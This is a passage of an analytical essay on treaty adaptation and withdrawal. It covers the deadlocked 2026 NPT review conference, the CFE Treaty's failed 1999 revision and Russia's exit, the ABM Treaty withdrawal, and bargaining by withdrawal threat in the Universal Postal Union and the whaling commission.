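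In 2010 the parties agreed on a 64-point action plan. A separate part of the same final document called for a 2012 conference on the Middle East zone, but the conference never met. Acheson (2015) wrote in *We can wait no longer*, on the opening day of the next review conference, that compliance with the disarmament points lagged far behind compliance with the rest. The parties have not agreed on a substantive final document since 2010. In 2015 the United States, Britain and Canada rejected the proposed terms for a Middle East conference, according to a policy brief from CIRGOM, at Laval University. In 2022 Russia alone blocked the final document because it referred to Ukraine's Zaporizhzhia nuclear power plant, which Russian forces had occupied.

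Earlier review conferences often failed. Only those of 1975, 1985, 2000 and 2010 ended with an agreed final document, and even the 1995 conference could not agree on a review of the treaty. But 2026 was the first time three in a row had failed.

### The conference of 2026

The eleventh review conference met in New York from 27 April to 22 May 2026. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons, had expired in February. In 2025 and again in 2026, the United States and Israel had bombed Iranian nuclear sites that were under IAEA safeguards, the inspections that check that nuclear material stays in peaceful use. On the conference's first day, the United States objected to Iran's nomination as one of more than thirty vice presidents, a largely ceremonial post.

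The conference's president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, circulated a draft on 5 May, unusually early, to leave time for bargaining. Revisions followed on 13, 17 and 21 May, and the last came at midnight as the final day began. Viet spoke of four versions, but Flatoff and Kimball (2026) count five in *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* and report that the text shrank from 13 pages to eight.

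Flatoff and Kimball's account, Hassan Elbahtimy's *The Anatomy of a Gridlock* (2026) and the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026) all show the deletions. Elbahtimy followed the last day from the hall.

| Subject | Earlier drafts | Final draft |
|---|---|---|
| Disarmament | Urgent action, a successor to New START, no first use of nuclear weapons | "Constructive dialogue" that could help later arms control talks |
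| Reports by the nuclear-weapon states | Interactive discussion in plenary in every review cycle | Private plenary, in the next cycle only |
| American nuclear weapons on allies' territory | A note that discussion continues | Nothing |
| North Korea | Concern about its nuclear weapons | Nothing |
| Zaporizhzhia | The IAEA's five safety principles for the plant | General wording on nuclear safety in war |
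| Human control over nuclear weapons | A reference to maintaining it | Nothing |
| Test ban treaty | Support for ratification and for monitoring | Support for ratification and for monitoring |

Flatoff and Kimball describe the five nuclear-weapon states working together to remove specific disarmament commitments, though the five agreed on little else. Separately, Russia opposed language on artificial intelligence in nuclear command systems, according to Rauf, and France rejected even a neutral mention of the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, although the mention survived. The United States tried to delete the support for the test ban treaty but failed because most other parties insisted on it.

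The deletion of the paragraph on American weapons abroad illustrates how reinterpretation can fail. The United States keeps nuclear bombs in several NATO countries whose pilots train to deliver them. Articles I and II of the NPT forbid transferring nuclear weapons, or control over them, to states without them. NATO members maintain that the arrangements predate the treaty and that the United States keeps control until the moment of use. Iran and many non-aligned states consider the arrangements a breach. The deleted paragraph recorded this debate without taking a side. Because the parties could not agree even to that, they are far from agreeing on how to interpret either article.

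### The paragraph on Iran

Iran's nuclear programme caused the final deadlock. The draft of 13 May, as quoted in the Arms Control Association's *Into the Final Week*, supported a diplomatic solution to "concerns regarding Iran's nuclear programme" and called for full cooperation with inspectors. Iran rejected even that because it named the country. The first draft had also noted concern about the attacks on Iranian nuclear facilities, but this was dropped after the United States opposed it. A general appeal against attacking nuclear sites remained. *International safeguards at 2026 NPT* (2026), a blog that compared the drafts, welcomed the change from calling for "maximum restraint" to strongly urging states to refrain.

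Only one paragraph of the final draft, on compliance, was in brackets, which mark text still in dispute. It ended with the statement that "Iran can never seek, develop or acquire any nuclear weapons". The statement added little to the law, since Article II already forbids all of this to every party without nuclear weapons. Iran objected to being singled out and to the lack of any mention of the attacks. The United States insisted on keeping the sentence, so one of the two countries would have objected whether it stayed or was removed.

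Viet announced that there was no agreement and withdrew the draft, when he could have put it to the conference and forced a government to object in public. AP's *Conference at UN to review nuclear nonproliferation treaty fails to reach agreement* (2026) quotes him as saying that "no one blocked consensus". His decision protected his neutrality but also let both governments avoid blame. The American delegate said he would have joined a consensus on the final draft and accused Iran of holding the other parties hostage.

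The United States then proposed saving the paragraphs on strengthening the review process as a separate decision. Japan supported this, but Russia and China refused to separate one part from the package. Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) adds Iran to the opponents and attributes the proposal to Viet. A preparatory committee had already failed to agree on strengthening the review process, according to Reaching Critical Will's *NPT Preparatory Committee concludes without adopting recommendations*. A Dutch proposal to hold the next conference in 2030 had too little support. The conference will meet in 2031, so any government that wants a review conference to agree on an interpretation of the treaty must wait at least five years to try again.

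### How much damage the failure did

Viet called a third failure "disastrous for this regime", and the American delegate suggested that the review process might have lost its relevance. Russia's delegate disagreed, arguing that the conference had fulfilled its mandate by reviewing the treaty, with or without a document. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, pointed out that the parties' legal obligations remain, but urged them to take the failures "very seriously".

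Some analysts had argued beforehand that the NPT does not need a consensus document, since inspections and the ban on acquiring weapons continue without one. Elbahtimy calls this a "self-soothing argument". He argues that a treaty's strength depends on its members' continued political support, and that the NPT's members can no longer agree even on its basic principles. Chatham House takes a similar view of the treaty's future but calls its record in stopping the spread of nuclear weapons impressive.

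The daily operation of the NPT seems fairly well protected, because the IAEA inspects under its own agreements with each state. The lack of agreement among the parties mainly affects interpretation. Since 2010 they have had no agreed answer to new questions, such as how the treaty applies to attacks on inspected facilities.

Adopting the final draft would not clearly have been better. Kimball (2026), in *Cracks in the Foundation of the NPT*, writes that it would have reaffirmed the decisions of 1995, 2000 and 2010, but Rauf compared the last two versions and found that the text only "recalled" those commitments. If he is right, a state could have cited a newer consensus text to argue that the old promises had lapsed. Because the draft was not adopted, the documents of 2000 and 2010 remained the latest agreed statements on disarmament, which may be why Elbahtimy found so much indifference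 among the treaty's traditional supporters.

The analysts also disagree about Iran's importance. Chatham House names the Iran conflict as the primary cause, though it adds that another dispute might have prevented agreement on the text. Rauf sees the Iran paragraph as only the trigger and the nuclear-weapon states' refusal to accept disarmament commitments as the underlying cause. Chatham House mainly recommends that states stop using review conferences to judge current crises, and it cites 1985, when Washington and Moscow set their differences aside to reach consensus. That would have helped in 2026, but a review of the NPT that avoids Iran's uranium, the bombing of inspected sites and North Korea's weapons would have little left to review.

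### Changing the inspections instead

The most important updates to the NPT happened outside the review conferences. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered that Iraq, an NPT party under IAEA safeguards, had run a secret nuclear weapons programme. Until then, IAEA inspectors had concentrated on the material and sites that governments declared, although Article III covers all nuclear material in a state's peaceful activities. In 1992 the IAEA's Board of Governors reaffirmed that the agency could request special inspections of undeclared sites.

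In 1997 the Board approved the Model Additional Protocol, which a state can conclude with the IAEA to supplement its existing agreement. The state must then report on more of its nuclear industry, from uranium mines to the manufacture of centrifuge parts. Inspectors may visit more places at short notice and take environmental samples, which can reveal traces of undeclared work. This did not require an amendment to the NPT, because Article III leaves the details of inspection to agreements between the IAEA and its member states. More than 140 states have brought an additional protocol into force.

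The weakness of this method is that each state decides for itself whether to accept an additional protocol. Brazil, Argentina and Egypt have none. Iran signed one in 2003 but never ratified it, and applied it voluntarily for two periods, the second ending in 2021. Review conferences have encouraged states to accept the protocol but cannot make it compulsory. As with amendments that bind only the states that ratify them, the stricter rules do not apply in some of the states where they would matter most.

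Export controls could affect states that had not consented to them. India's nuclear explosion in 1974 used plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. The main exporting countries responded by forming the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which agrees on common conditions for nuclear sales. In 1992 its members decided to require IAEA safeguards on all of a buyer's nuclear activities. The group now has 48 members, and a non-member that wants their technology has to meet conditions it had no part in writing. But no court enforces the group's guidelines. Members apply them through their own laws, and the group can make exceptions, as it did in 2008 for India, which has never joined the NPT.

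Both changes tightened the rules on states without nuclear weapons, or on buyers. Neither required anything more of the five nuclear-weapon states under Article VI, because exporters and inspectors cannot make them disarm. The regime could therefore adapt to secret programmes without the consent of every party, but it couldn't adapt to the grievance over disarmament that has divided the review conferences.

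### Does review keep states in the treaty?

Any party may leave the NPT if it decides that "extraordinary events" related to the treaty's subject have jeopardised its supreme interests. Article X requires three months' notice to all other parties and the UN Security Council, with a statement of those events. Many treaties require longer notice, but giving notice under the NPT draws immediate scrutiny because the Security Council can impose sanctions.

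Only North Korea has announced its withdrawal from the treaty. In early 1993 the IAEA asked for a special inspection of two undeclared sites there. North Korea refused, and on 12 March it gave notice of withdrawal. It suspended the withdrawal on 11 June, one day before it would have taken effect. In January 2003 it announced that it was ending the suspension and claimed that only one day of notice remained. Other parties do not recognise the withdrawal as valid, according to the Arms Control Association, but North Korea tested a nuclear weapon in 2006. The stricter reading of the IAEA's powers thus contributed to the only announced withdrawal, which shows that reinterpretation can make staying in a treaty less attractive. This is not an argument against the reading, since a state with nothing to hide would have had less reason to leave.

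The record does not show that successful review conferences prevent withdrawal from the NPT. North Korea gave its first notice of withdrawal after the failed conference of 1990, but its second came less than three years after the agreement of 2000, and no state has left during the sixteen years of deadlock since 2010. North Korea is the only state to have withdrawn, so the comparison proves very little. Every conference since 1975 has at least given unhappy governments a place to complain. After the attacks of June 2025, Iran's parliament began preparing a bill to leave the NPT, yet Iran still sent a delegation to the 2026 conference in New York and argued over the wording. It may have valued the forum, or it may have feared that withdrawal would lead to more bombing.

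Other explanations account for the lack of exits at least as well. Most parties do not want nuclear weapons and benefit from their neighbours' promises not to build them, so they would gain little by leaving, whatever the conferences decide. Some governments that might otherwise want a bomb have an American security guarantee instead. NATO states used this argument in 2026 to defend the weapons stationed on their territory, warning that without the guarantee some allies might reconsider. A state that leaves also loses access to most nuclear trade and signals that it may be building a weapon. Finally, the treaty's central obligation is a ban, which does not go out of date as a numerical limit can.

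Governments angry about disarmament also turned to the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which bans possession as well as use. A UN conference adopted it in 2017 with 122 votes in favour, and it entered into force in 2021. It had 75 parties and 26 further signatories when its first review conference opened on 30 November 2026, according to UA.News' *First conference to review nuclear weapons ban treaty opens at UN* (2026). Its members regard it as compatible with the NPT, so a state can join it in protest without leaving the NPT.

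The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons may have reduced the pressure to withdraw from the NPT, but its supporters want fewer nuclear weapons, and there is no sign that many of them were close to withdrawing. The new treaty could also draw support away from the NPT. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Is it time to ditch the NPT?* (2019) explored abandoning the NPT in favour of the new treaty. So far, its members have stayed in both.

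They also find it easier to agree, because none of the nine countries that have or probably have nuclear weapons takes part. The December declaration warned about AI in nuclear command and early warning systems and called on nuclear-armed states to keep their weapons under human control (*U.N. weapons conference, warning of AI use, urges nuclear nations*, Los Angeles Times, 2026). Seventy-five governments therefore support the reference to human control that the NPT parties had dropped in May.

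## A revised treaty that never took effect: Conventional Armed Forces in Europe

The parties to the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (the CFE Treaty) agreed on new terms, unlike the NPT's parties at their recent review conferences. All 30 signed a thorough revision in Istanbul in November 1999, but only three completed ratification, so the 1990 terms still applied when Russia left in 2023.

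### Equal ceilings for two blocs

The 16 members of NATO and the six members of the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet-led alliance, signed the CFE Treaty in Paris on 19 November 1990. The Soviet Union had far more heavy weapons in Europe, and Western governments had long feared a sudden armoured attack. The treaty gave each bloc the same ceiling in five categories of weapon between the Atlantic and the Ural Mountains. It also limited any single state to about a third of the two blocs' combined total. NTI, an American nuclear security non-profit, provides the text.

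| Category | Ceiling for each bloc | Ceiling for any one state |
|---|---|---|
| Battle tanks | 20,000 | 13,300 |
| Armoured combat vehicles | 30,000 | 20,000 |
| Artillery | 20,000 | 13,700 |
| Combat aircraft | 6,800 | 5,150 |
| Attack helicopters | 2,000 | 1,500 |

The Soviet Union could keep two thirds of its bloc's tanks but could no longer outnumber NATO. The members of each bloc divided their bloc's ceiling among themselves. A state could later raise its share on 90 days' notice, but if the bloc had no room left under its ceiling, another member had to give up the same amount. The treaty also set lower ceilings for zones closer to Germany, and separate ones for the "flanks", the northern and southern edges of the area, so that neither side could mass its forces for a surprise attack.

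The parties exchanged detailed data on their forces every year and had to admit inspectors. By the end of 1996 they had carried out more than 2,700 inspections, according to the U.S. Senate's *Flank Document Agreement to the CFE Treaty* (1997), which reproduces President Clinton's message on the first revision.

Rosa Hernández (2023), in *Russia Formally Withdraws From CFE Treaty*, reports that more than 72,000 weapons were eliminated. Graef, in *The end of the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe*, gives a range from 50,000 to more than 70,000, depending on the period counted. Voluntary cuts may explain part of the difference. *The Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE) Treaty* (Arms Control Association, 2023) lists more than 52,000 reductions under the treaty by 2008 and almost 18,000 beyond what it required, which add up to about 70,000.

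### What enlargement did to the arithmetic

By the time the treaty entered into force, in November 1992, the Warsaw Pact and the Soviet Union had dissolved. Eight successor states had divided the Soviet share of the weapons at Tashkent that May. The addition of these states and the division of Czechoslovakia raised the number of parties from 22 to 30.

The treaty still defined the two blocs by listing their members. Its drafters had foreseen that a state might want to change sides, but they provided only that any party could then call an extraordinary conference. They included no rule for moving a state's weapons from one bloc's total to the other's. Poland, Hungary and the Czech Republic joined NATO in 1999, and Bulgaria, Romania and Slovakia followed in 2004. By then every Warsaw Pact signatory except the Soviet Union was in NATO, directly or through its successors, but the treaty still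 counted all six states in the eastern bloc.

The 1990 text allowed each bloc 78,800 weapons across the five categories. In January 2007, according to the Arms Control Association, the 22 NATO members in the treaty had a combined limit of 101,697, 29 percent more than the ceiling for one bloc. Russia's limit was 28,216. The treaty was designed for parity, but it now allowed the NATO members 3.6 times as many weapons as Russia.

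The 22 NATO members declared 61,281 weapons, fewer than the 16 original members had been allowed in 1990, and Russia declared 23,266. Both were well below their limits, so the ceilings as a whole were not forcing anyone to disarm further. Russia's practical complaints were about where it could station its weapons and about the new NATO members next to it that had no limits.

### The flank agreement of 1996

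Russia raised the first of these complaints early in 1993. The treaty's negotiators had drawn the flank zone before the Soviet Union broke up, and it now restricted how Russia and Ukraine could deploy forces inside their own borders. Russia had to find room for troops returning from Central Europe and was soon fighting in Chechnya, which lay in the zone. Walkling reports in *CFE 'Flank' Accord Enters into Force; Senate Warns Russia on Deployments* that in November 1995 Russia met its overall ceilings but exceeded its flank limits. It was therefore already in breach when the other parties agreed to change the terms.

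NATO proposed a solution in September 1995, and all 30 parties adopted it on 31 May 1996. Russia kept its old flank limits, but they now applied to a smaller zone that excluded Pskov, Volgograd, Astrakhan and part of Rostov. Russia also received higher limits for the original, larger zone.

| Limits on Russia | Tanks | Armoured combat vehicles | Artillery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original limit, now for the smaller zone | 1,300 | 1,380 | 1,680 |
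| Original zone, from May 1996 | 1,897 | 4,397 | 2,422 |
| Original zone, from 31 May 1999 | 1,800 | 3,700 | 2,400 |

Russia's total for the treaty area did not change. In return for the higher flank limits, Russia accepted up to ten extra inspections a year, more frequent reports on the flank zone and a cap on armoured vehicles in each region removed from the zone. Ukraine received a similar change for the Odessa region.

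Any party to the CFE Treaty can veto a change to it, so the flank agreement needed the approval of all 30 governments. They applied parts of it provisionally from the day they adopted it and set a deadline for approval, which they later extended to 15 May 1997. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Final document of the first conference*, the official record of the approvals, lists eleven in the last three days, four of them on the final day. The agreement came into force 349 days after its adoption.

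The United States nearly missed the deadline too. Clinton sent the agreement to the Senate on 7 April 1997, and the Congressional Record (1997) contains a complaint that he had wasted a year and then demanded a decision within about a month. The Senate approved it unanimously on 14 May, with conditions. In a statement reproduced by the Acronym Institute (1997), Clinton said the agreement would help with the wider revision of the treaty and with NATO enlargement. Senator Joseph Biden had made the same connection more critically at a hearing, asking whether the administration had sold out the Caucasus "in order to get Poland in".

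The agreement mainly disadvantaged Azerbaijan, Georgia, Moldova and Ukraine, which feared that Russia would use the new flexibility to keep troops on their territory. The Jamestown Foundation reported that they had serious reservations. All four eventually approved it, but declared that it did not authorise foreign forces on their soil. Most other parties gave up nothing and had little reason to refuse.

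The flank agreement shows that a treaty with a hard veto can be adapted when the change is small, few states lose by it and a deadline forces slow governments to act. But the agreement did not restore compliance. Rosa Hernández writes that Russia's heavy weapons in the Caucasus exceeded even the 1996 limits. Russia called the excess temporary. When it approved the agreement, it had also told the other parties that the next revision should abolish the zones.

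### The Adapted Treaty

Negotiations on that revision began in early 1997, and the parties signed the result in Istanbul on 19 November 1999. The OSCE's *Agreement on Adaptation of the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe* (1999) dropped the treaty's division of states into two blocs. (The OSCE is the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe, to which all the parties belong.) Instead, a national ceiling would limit all the weapons each state owned in the treaty area, and a territorial ceiling would limit the tanks, armoured vehicles and artillery on its soil, including those of its allies.

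Germany, for example, had a national ceiling of 3,444 tanks and a territorial ceiling of 4,704, so if it held its full national quota, allies could station 1,260 tanks there. Poland's two ceilings were both 1,730. Foreign tanks could stay in Poland permanently only if Poland kept fewer than 1,730 of its own, which addressed Russia's fear that NATO would move large forces east. Poland could temporarily exceed its territorial ceiling by up to 153 tanks, or by up to 459 in exceptional circumstances, but exceeding it by more than 153 would trigger a conference of the parties within seven days. The Adapted Treaty also required the host state's advance consent to any foreign forces, unless the UN Security Council had authorised them.

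The Adapted Treaty would have made later changes to the ceilings much easier. A state could have raised its national ceiling on 90 days' notice if any other party lowered its own by the same amount, since the treaty no longer divided its parties into two blocs. Each state's gains over five years would have been capped, for example at 150 tanks for a large army and 67 for Denmark. A bigger increase would have taken effect unless another party objected within 60 days. None of these changes would have required a parliamentary vote. The Adapted Treaty also let other European states join, which the original did not. But these provisions could not operate until 30 governments had ratified the agreement containing them.

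The Adapted Treaty left two Russian complaints largely unresolved. Russia still had a sub-ceiling for its flank regions, which kept the limit of 1,300 tanks but raised the limit on armoured vehicles from 1,380 to 2,140. The balance between NATO and Russian totals also changed little. The combined limit for the same 22 NATO members would have fallen by about 9,000 weapons to 92,678, while Russia's would have stayed at 28,216.

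### The Istanbul commitments

On the day they signed the Adapted Treaty, the parties adopted a Final Act containing political commitments. The Final Act and a declaration from the OSCE summit recorded Russia's promises to withdraw its forces from Moldova by the end of 2002 and to reduce and eventually end its military presence in Georgia. The parties also promised to move quickly towards ratification.

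Belarus ratified the Adapted Treaty in 2000, Kazakhstan in 2003 and Russia in 2004. Ukraine's parliament also approved it, but Ukraine never deposited its instrument of ratification, the document that makes the decision count internationally. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Agreement on Adaptation of the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe* therefore lists only three ratifications. No NATO member ratified, because the allies wanted Russia first to comply with the new weapons limits and withdraw its forces from Georgia and Moldova. In 2002 they accepted that Russia had met the weapons limits, which left withdrawal as their only remaining condition.

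NATO argued that Russia's promises were part of the bargain that produced the Adapted Treaty. The treaty's central new principle was host-state consent, and Russian troops were in Moldova and parts of Georgia against the wishes of those governments. If NATO members had ratified first, they would have accepted a rule that Russia was already breaking and given up their main means of making Russia comply.

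Russia replied that it had ratified the revised treaty and met the limits, and that its dealings with Georgia and Moldova were separate matters. In a statement attached to Russia's ratification, the State Duma, the lower house of parliament, accused NATO members of having "invented pretexts" for delay. It pointed out that they too had committed in the Final Act to ratify without delay. It also complained of "grey areas" in Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania. These three countries joined NATO in 2004, as did Slovenia, and none of the four had any limit on its own forces or on the allied forces it could host. They could not join the original treaty, and the revised treaty, which was open to them, was not in force.

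The texts give each side some support. The preamble of the Adapted Treaty "takes note" of the Final Act and the political commitments of certain parties, so NATO did not invent the link later. But Article 31 required only 30 ratifications for entry into force and did not mention troops. Signing the Adapted Treaty did not oblige any state to ratify it, so NATO members were entitled to wait. Waiting also kept their Baltic allies outside the limits that Russia wanted.

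The linkage led Russia to remove some of its ammunition from Moldova and to sign an agreement with Georgia in March 2006 to withdraw its forces. Graef attributes the remaining deadlock to the unresolved status of the breakaway regions of Abkhazia, South Ossetia and Trans-Dniester.

### From suspension to withdrawal

In June 2007 Russia called an extraordinary conference and made six demands, including lower total limits for NATO members and an end to Russia's flank limits. It also wanted the Adapted Treaty to enter into force, or at least to be applied temporarily, as the parties had successfully done with parts of the flank agreement. None of the demands won full support. On 14 July President Putin announced that Russia would suspend the original treaty, effective 12 December.

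NATO members offered Russia a package of parallel steps only after Putin's announcement. They would move towards ratification while Russia resolved the remaining disputes over its forces in Georgia and Moldova. If they had offered the package two or three years earlier, it would have better tested whether Russia wanted the Adapted Treaty or a reason to stop inspections.

The CFE Treaty permits withdrawal on much the same grounds as the NPT, with 150 days' notice, but it does not mention suspension. Six states, including the United States, Britain and Turkey, recorded objections to Russia's suspension with the Dutch government, the treaty's depositary. Russia answered in July 2008 that "the greater includes the lesser", so a state that may leave permanently may also stop temporarily. The argument has some appeal, but withdrawal and suspension have different effects. A state that withdraws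 loses its seat in the Joint Consultative Group, where the parties discuss compliance, and its right to have the others meet their obligations. Russia stopped sending detailed data and admitting inspectors, but it continued to attend the Group, and NATO members went on meeting their own obligations for almost four years.

A new attempt to revise the treaty began in 2010, under the Obama administration, and failed in 2011. It included all 30 parties and the six NATO members outside the treaty. The Arms Control Association reports that Russia would not accept the principle of host-state consent or resume compliance with the original treaty. Russia had fought a war with Georgia in August 2008 and then recognised Abkhazia and South Ossetia as independent states, so the two sides no longer agreed on whose consent was needed. On 22 November 2011 the United States announced that it would no longer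 send Russia data or accept Russian inspections. Other NATO members and Moldova did the same, but all of them kept applying the treaty to the other parties.

In March 2015, a year after annexing Crimea, Russia left the Joint Consultative Group. *NATO freezes Cold War-era treaty after Russia withdraws* (Cook and Morris, 2023), an Associated Press report, dates Russia's announcement of a complete withdrawal to 2015, but Graef's more detailed account mentions only its departure from the group.

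Putin formally began Russia's withdrawal on 10 May 2023, more than a year after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Russia gave notice on 9 June and ceased to be a party on 7 November. In its notice, Russia cited NATO's enlargement without a matching change in the treaty's membership and groups, NATO's failure to ratify the Adapted Treaty, and transfers of conventional arms, presumably to Ukraine. Deputy foreign minister Sergei Ryabkov also blamed Finland and Sweden's decisions to give up military non-alignment.

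On the same day NATO announced that its members in the treaty would suspend it "for as long as necessary". Poland stopped applying it at once, the United States after 30 days and Germany only in April 2024. *NATO Allies Suspend Participation in CFE Treaty* (Giveh and Kimball 2023) quotes the American reasoning that the allies should not be bound by a treaty that did not bind Russia. In 2007 many of the allies had denied that the treaty allowed suspension at all, but they now had the stronger argument that Russia, whose forces had been the main reason for the treaty, had left it. Germany said that it would keep to its national limits and could resume full implementation if Russia's behaviour changed fundamentally. Poland did not rule out leaving altogether.

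### Would ratification have kept Russia in?

Russia's behaviour is the best evidence that it might have stayed in the treaty if NATO members had ratified the adapted version. It ratified the Adapted Treaty when no NATO member had, demanded its entry into force in 2004 and 2007, and still listed the failure to ratify among its reasons for leaving in 2023. If NATO members had ratified in, say, 2003, they would have removed that grievance. The Baltic states could also have joined, giving Russia the prospect of inspections there, which it would have lost by leaving.

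The Adapted Treaty would not have given Russia everything it wanted. It kept the flank limits, which Russia had exceeded for years and still wanted to abolish in 2007. It also reduced NATO's combined limit by only 9 percent, when Russia was asking for lower totals. A State Department official told Rosa Hernández that Russia had not fully met its obligations even before 2007. That is hard to fully reconcile with NATO's acceptance in 2002 that Russia met the adapted limits, though the official may have meant the original flank limits or the Russian forces in Georgia and Moldova.

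The wars in Georgia and Ukraine are a more serious problem for the argument. The Adapted Treaty forbade a party to station weapons in another's territory without its consent, so the invasion of Georgia in 2008 and the seizure of Crimea in 2014 would have broken it. Russia could hardly have accepted inspections of its units there on Georgian or Ukrainian terms. Its reasons for fighting these wars had little to do with tank ceilings, so a working treaty would probably not have made them less likely.

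Graef argues that the parties never agreed on Russia's place in Europe and so could not reform the treaties that depended on such agreement. He also notes that the CFE Treaty was never updated for new technology. The Adapted Treaty kept the five weapons categories from 1990, which do not limit long-range precision missiles and largely leave out uncrewed weapons. Even if ratified, it would have needed another revision by the time of the war in Ukraine.

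Ratification between 2002 and 2007 would therefore probably have prevented or delayed Russia's 2007 suspension, because Russia would have lost its best argument for suspending and gained something worth keeping. It probably would not have prevented a break after 2008 or 2014. Even a delay would have had some value, since inspectors would have kept access to Russian bases for longer.

### The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty

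In the dispute over the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, it was the United States that wanted new terms. The 1972 treaty with the Soviet Union banned nationwide defences against long-range missiles and let each side keep 100 interceptors at each of two sites. A 1974 amendment allowed only one site each. Any change needed both governments' consent, and either could withdraw with six months' notice, on grounds similar to those in the CFE Treaty.

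In September 1997 American and Russian negotiators signed agreements clarifying which defences against shorter-range missiles the ABM Treaty allowed. Another agreement would have made Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine parties alongside Russia, giving three more governments a say over any later amendment. The Senate had prepared for this four months earlier. According to Walkling, one condition it attached to the CFE flank agreement required the president to submit to it any agreement that added parties to the ABM Treaty. One objection in the Congressional Record was that the condition was improper because it had nothing to do with the flanks. Clinton never submitted the 1997 agreements, which Senate opponents of the ABM Treaty were eager to defeat.

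Clinton then sought a larger change that would permit 100 interceptors in Alaska to defend against a small attack from a country such as North Korea. American officials reportedly offered to help Russia finish a radar station in Siberia in return. Russia refused, arguing that limits on nuclear missiles depended on the ABM Treaty. In September 2000, Clinton left the decision on deployment to his successor.

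George W. Bush did not want an amendment that kept most of the limits. His administration planned tests that the ABM Treaty prohibited and proposed that the United States and Russia move beyond it together. Russia was reportedly prepared to tolerate more testing but insisted on keeping the treaty. Bush gave notice of withdrawal on 13 December 2001. Putin called it a mistake but said it did not threaten Russia's security. The withdrawal took effect on 13 June 2002, and the next day Russia declared that it was no longer bound by START II, a 1993 treaty on nuclear warheads that had never entered into force.

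The American withdrawal followed more directly on a refusal to revise the treaty than Russia's did. The United States also gave the required notice, whereas Russia stopped performing the CFE Treaty sixteen years before it formally left. But it is no clearer that a concession would have kept the United States in. An amendment allowing one site in Alaska might have satisfied Clinton, but Bush also wanted defences at sea and in the air.

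In both disputes, the dissatisfied government demanded more while the other side refused. In 2004 the Duma mainly asked NATO members to ratify a text they had signed, though it also expected new NATO members to lower their ceilings later. By 2007 Russia wanted lower limits for NATO as a whole and no flank limits for itself. In less than two years, and after a change of president, the United States went from asking for one site to rejecting the ABM Treaty altogether.

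## Renegotiation under threat of withdrawal

A government that cannot get new terms through ordinary negotiation can threaten to withdraw unless the other parties change the treaty. This is a bargaining move only if there are terms on which the government would stay. If there are none, it has already decided to leave, and its notice only begins the withdrawal period. For example, George W. Bush no longer wanted to amend the ABM Treaty when he gave notice of withdrawal.

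Suppose the herring state whose new trawlers could catch 120,000 tonnes a year threatens to leave unless its limit rises from 50,000 tonnes to 70,000. If the threat is real, the other nine states are better off agreeing, since an extra 20,000 tonnes harms the stock less than an extra 70,000. If it is a bluff, they will have raised the limit unnecessarily. They cannot tell which it is, and each of them could make the same demand next year. If all ten states had limits of 70,000 tonnes, the total catch would rise from 500,000 tonnes to 700,000.

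Observers cannot tell from the legal form of an exit whether a state is bluffing, or whether it is bargaining at all. Good Authority's *Good to know*, by the political scientists Inken von Borzyskowski and Felicity Vabulas, describes leaving an organisation as a process that can run from a threat through an announcement and a waiting period to exit, and sometimes to a return. The waiting period is usually six months to a year. A state can still be bargaining after it has given formal notice, as the United States was with the Universal Postal Union in 2019, or it can have decided to leave before giving notice, as the European Union had with the Energy Charter Treaty.

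### The postal union's emergency congress

The Universal Postal Union, a UN agency with more than 190 members, regulates international mail, including what postal services pay one another for delivering it. When a seller in Shenzhen posts a phone case to Ohio, the Chinese post collects the postage and pays the US Postal Service for delivery within the United States. Online shopping multiplied such packets, and the Trump administration complained that the rates penalised the United States and benefited carriers in countries like China. In October 2018 it announced that the United States would leave in a year unless the union changed radically, according to The Financial Express' *US for dramatic reform of global postal union to avoid pull-out* (2019).

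The union reviews its rates at every regular congress, but the next one was not due until 2020. In June 2019 the members voted to hold an extraordinary congress. The Universal Postal Union's *UPU member countries narrow options on remuneration rates by rejecting Option B* attributes the vote to concerns that several countries had raised about uncovered costs and distorted markets. The congress opened in Geneva on 24 September, a few weeks before the American deadline.

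Delegates started with three options. Option A kept the existing rate structure but brought forward increases the members had already planned. Option B, which the United States backed, let postal operators set their own rates. Option C sped up the increases and phased in self-declared rates between 2021 and 2025. On the first day, Option B lost a secret ballot by 78 votes to 57, with nine abstentions. CEP-Research's *UPU members reject US-backed option to shake up terminal dues* (2019) called the vote closer than expected.

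The next day the congress approved a compromise, Option V, by acclamation. The United States, China and a group of European countries had worked it out, and about 30 countries then joined the consultations, according to *U.S. to remain in the Universal Postal Union*, a report by the American letter carriers' union, NALC. Countries that import more than 75,000 tonnes of mail and parcels could set their own rates from July 2020, and a second tier of importers could follow in January 2021 (Supply Chain Dive, 2019). Option V also caps the annual increases, which protects online buyers and sellers from sudden jumps, according to the Universal Postal Union's *Factsheet* (2019).

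The United States therefore got most of Option B the day after a majority had rejected it, and it stayed in the union. The Universal Postal Union's *UPU member countries reach unanimous agreement on postal remuneration rates* quotes the director general, Bishar Hussein, as saying that members had "averted the possible exit of one of our member countries". The threat seems to have made the change earlier and larger, but it did not create the demand. Fifty-seven members had voted for the most radical option, and even the option closest to the existing rules would have raised rates sooner than planned.

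### Japan and the whaling commission

The International Whaling Commission (IWC) sets catch limits in the Schedule, an annex to its 1946 convention, and a change to the Schedule needs a three-fourths majority. In 1982 the members adopted a moratorium on commercial whaling. Japan spent decades trying to reverse the decision.

In September 2018 Japan proposed a package called the "Way Forward" at the commission's meeting in Florianópolis, Brazil. It included a Sustainable Whaling Committee, catch limits for commercial whaling, and a diplomatic conference to replace the three-fourths rule with a simple majority. Japan's delegation warned that the country might have to reconsider its membership if the commission ruled out commercial whaling.

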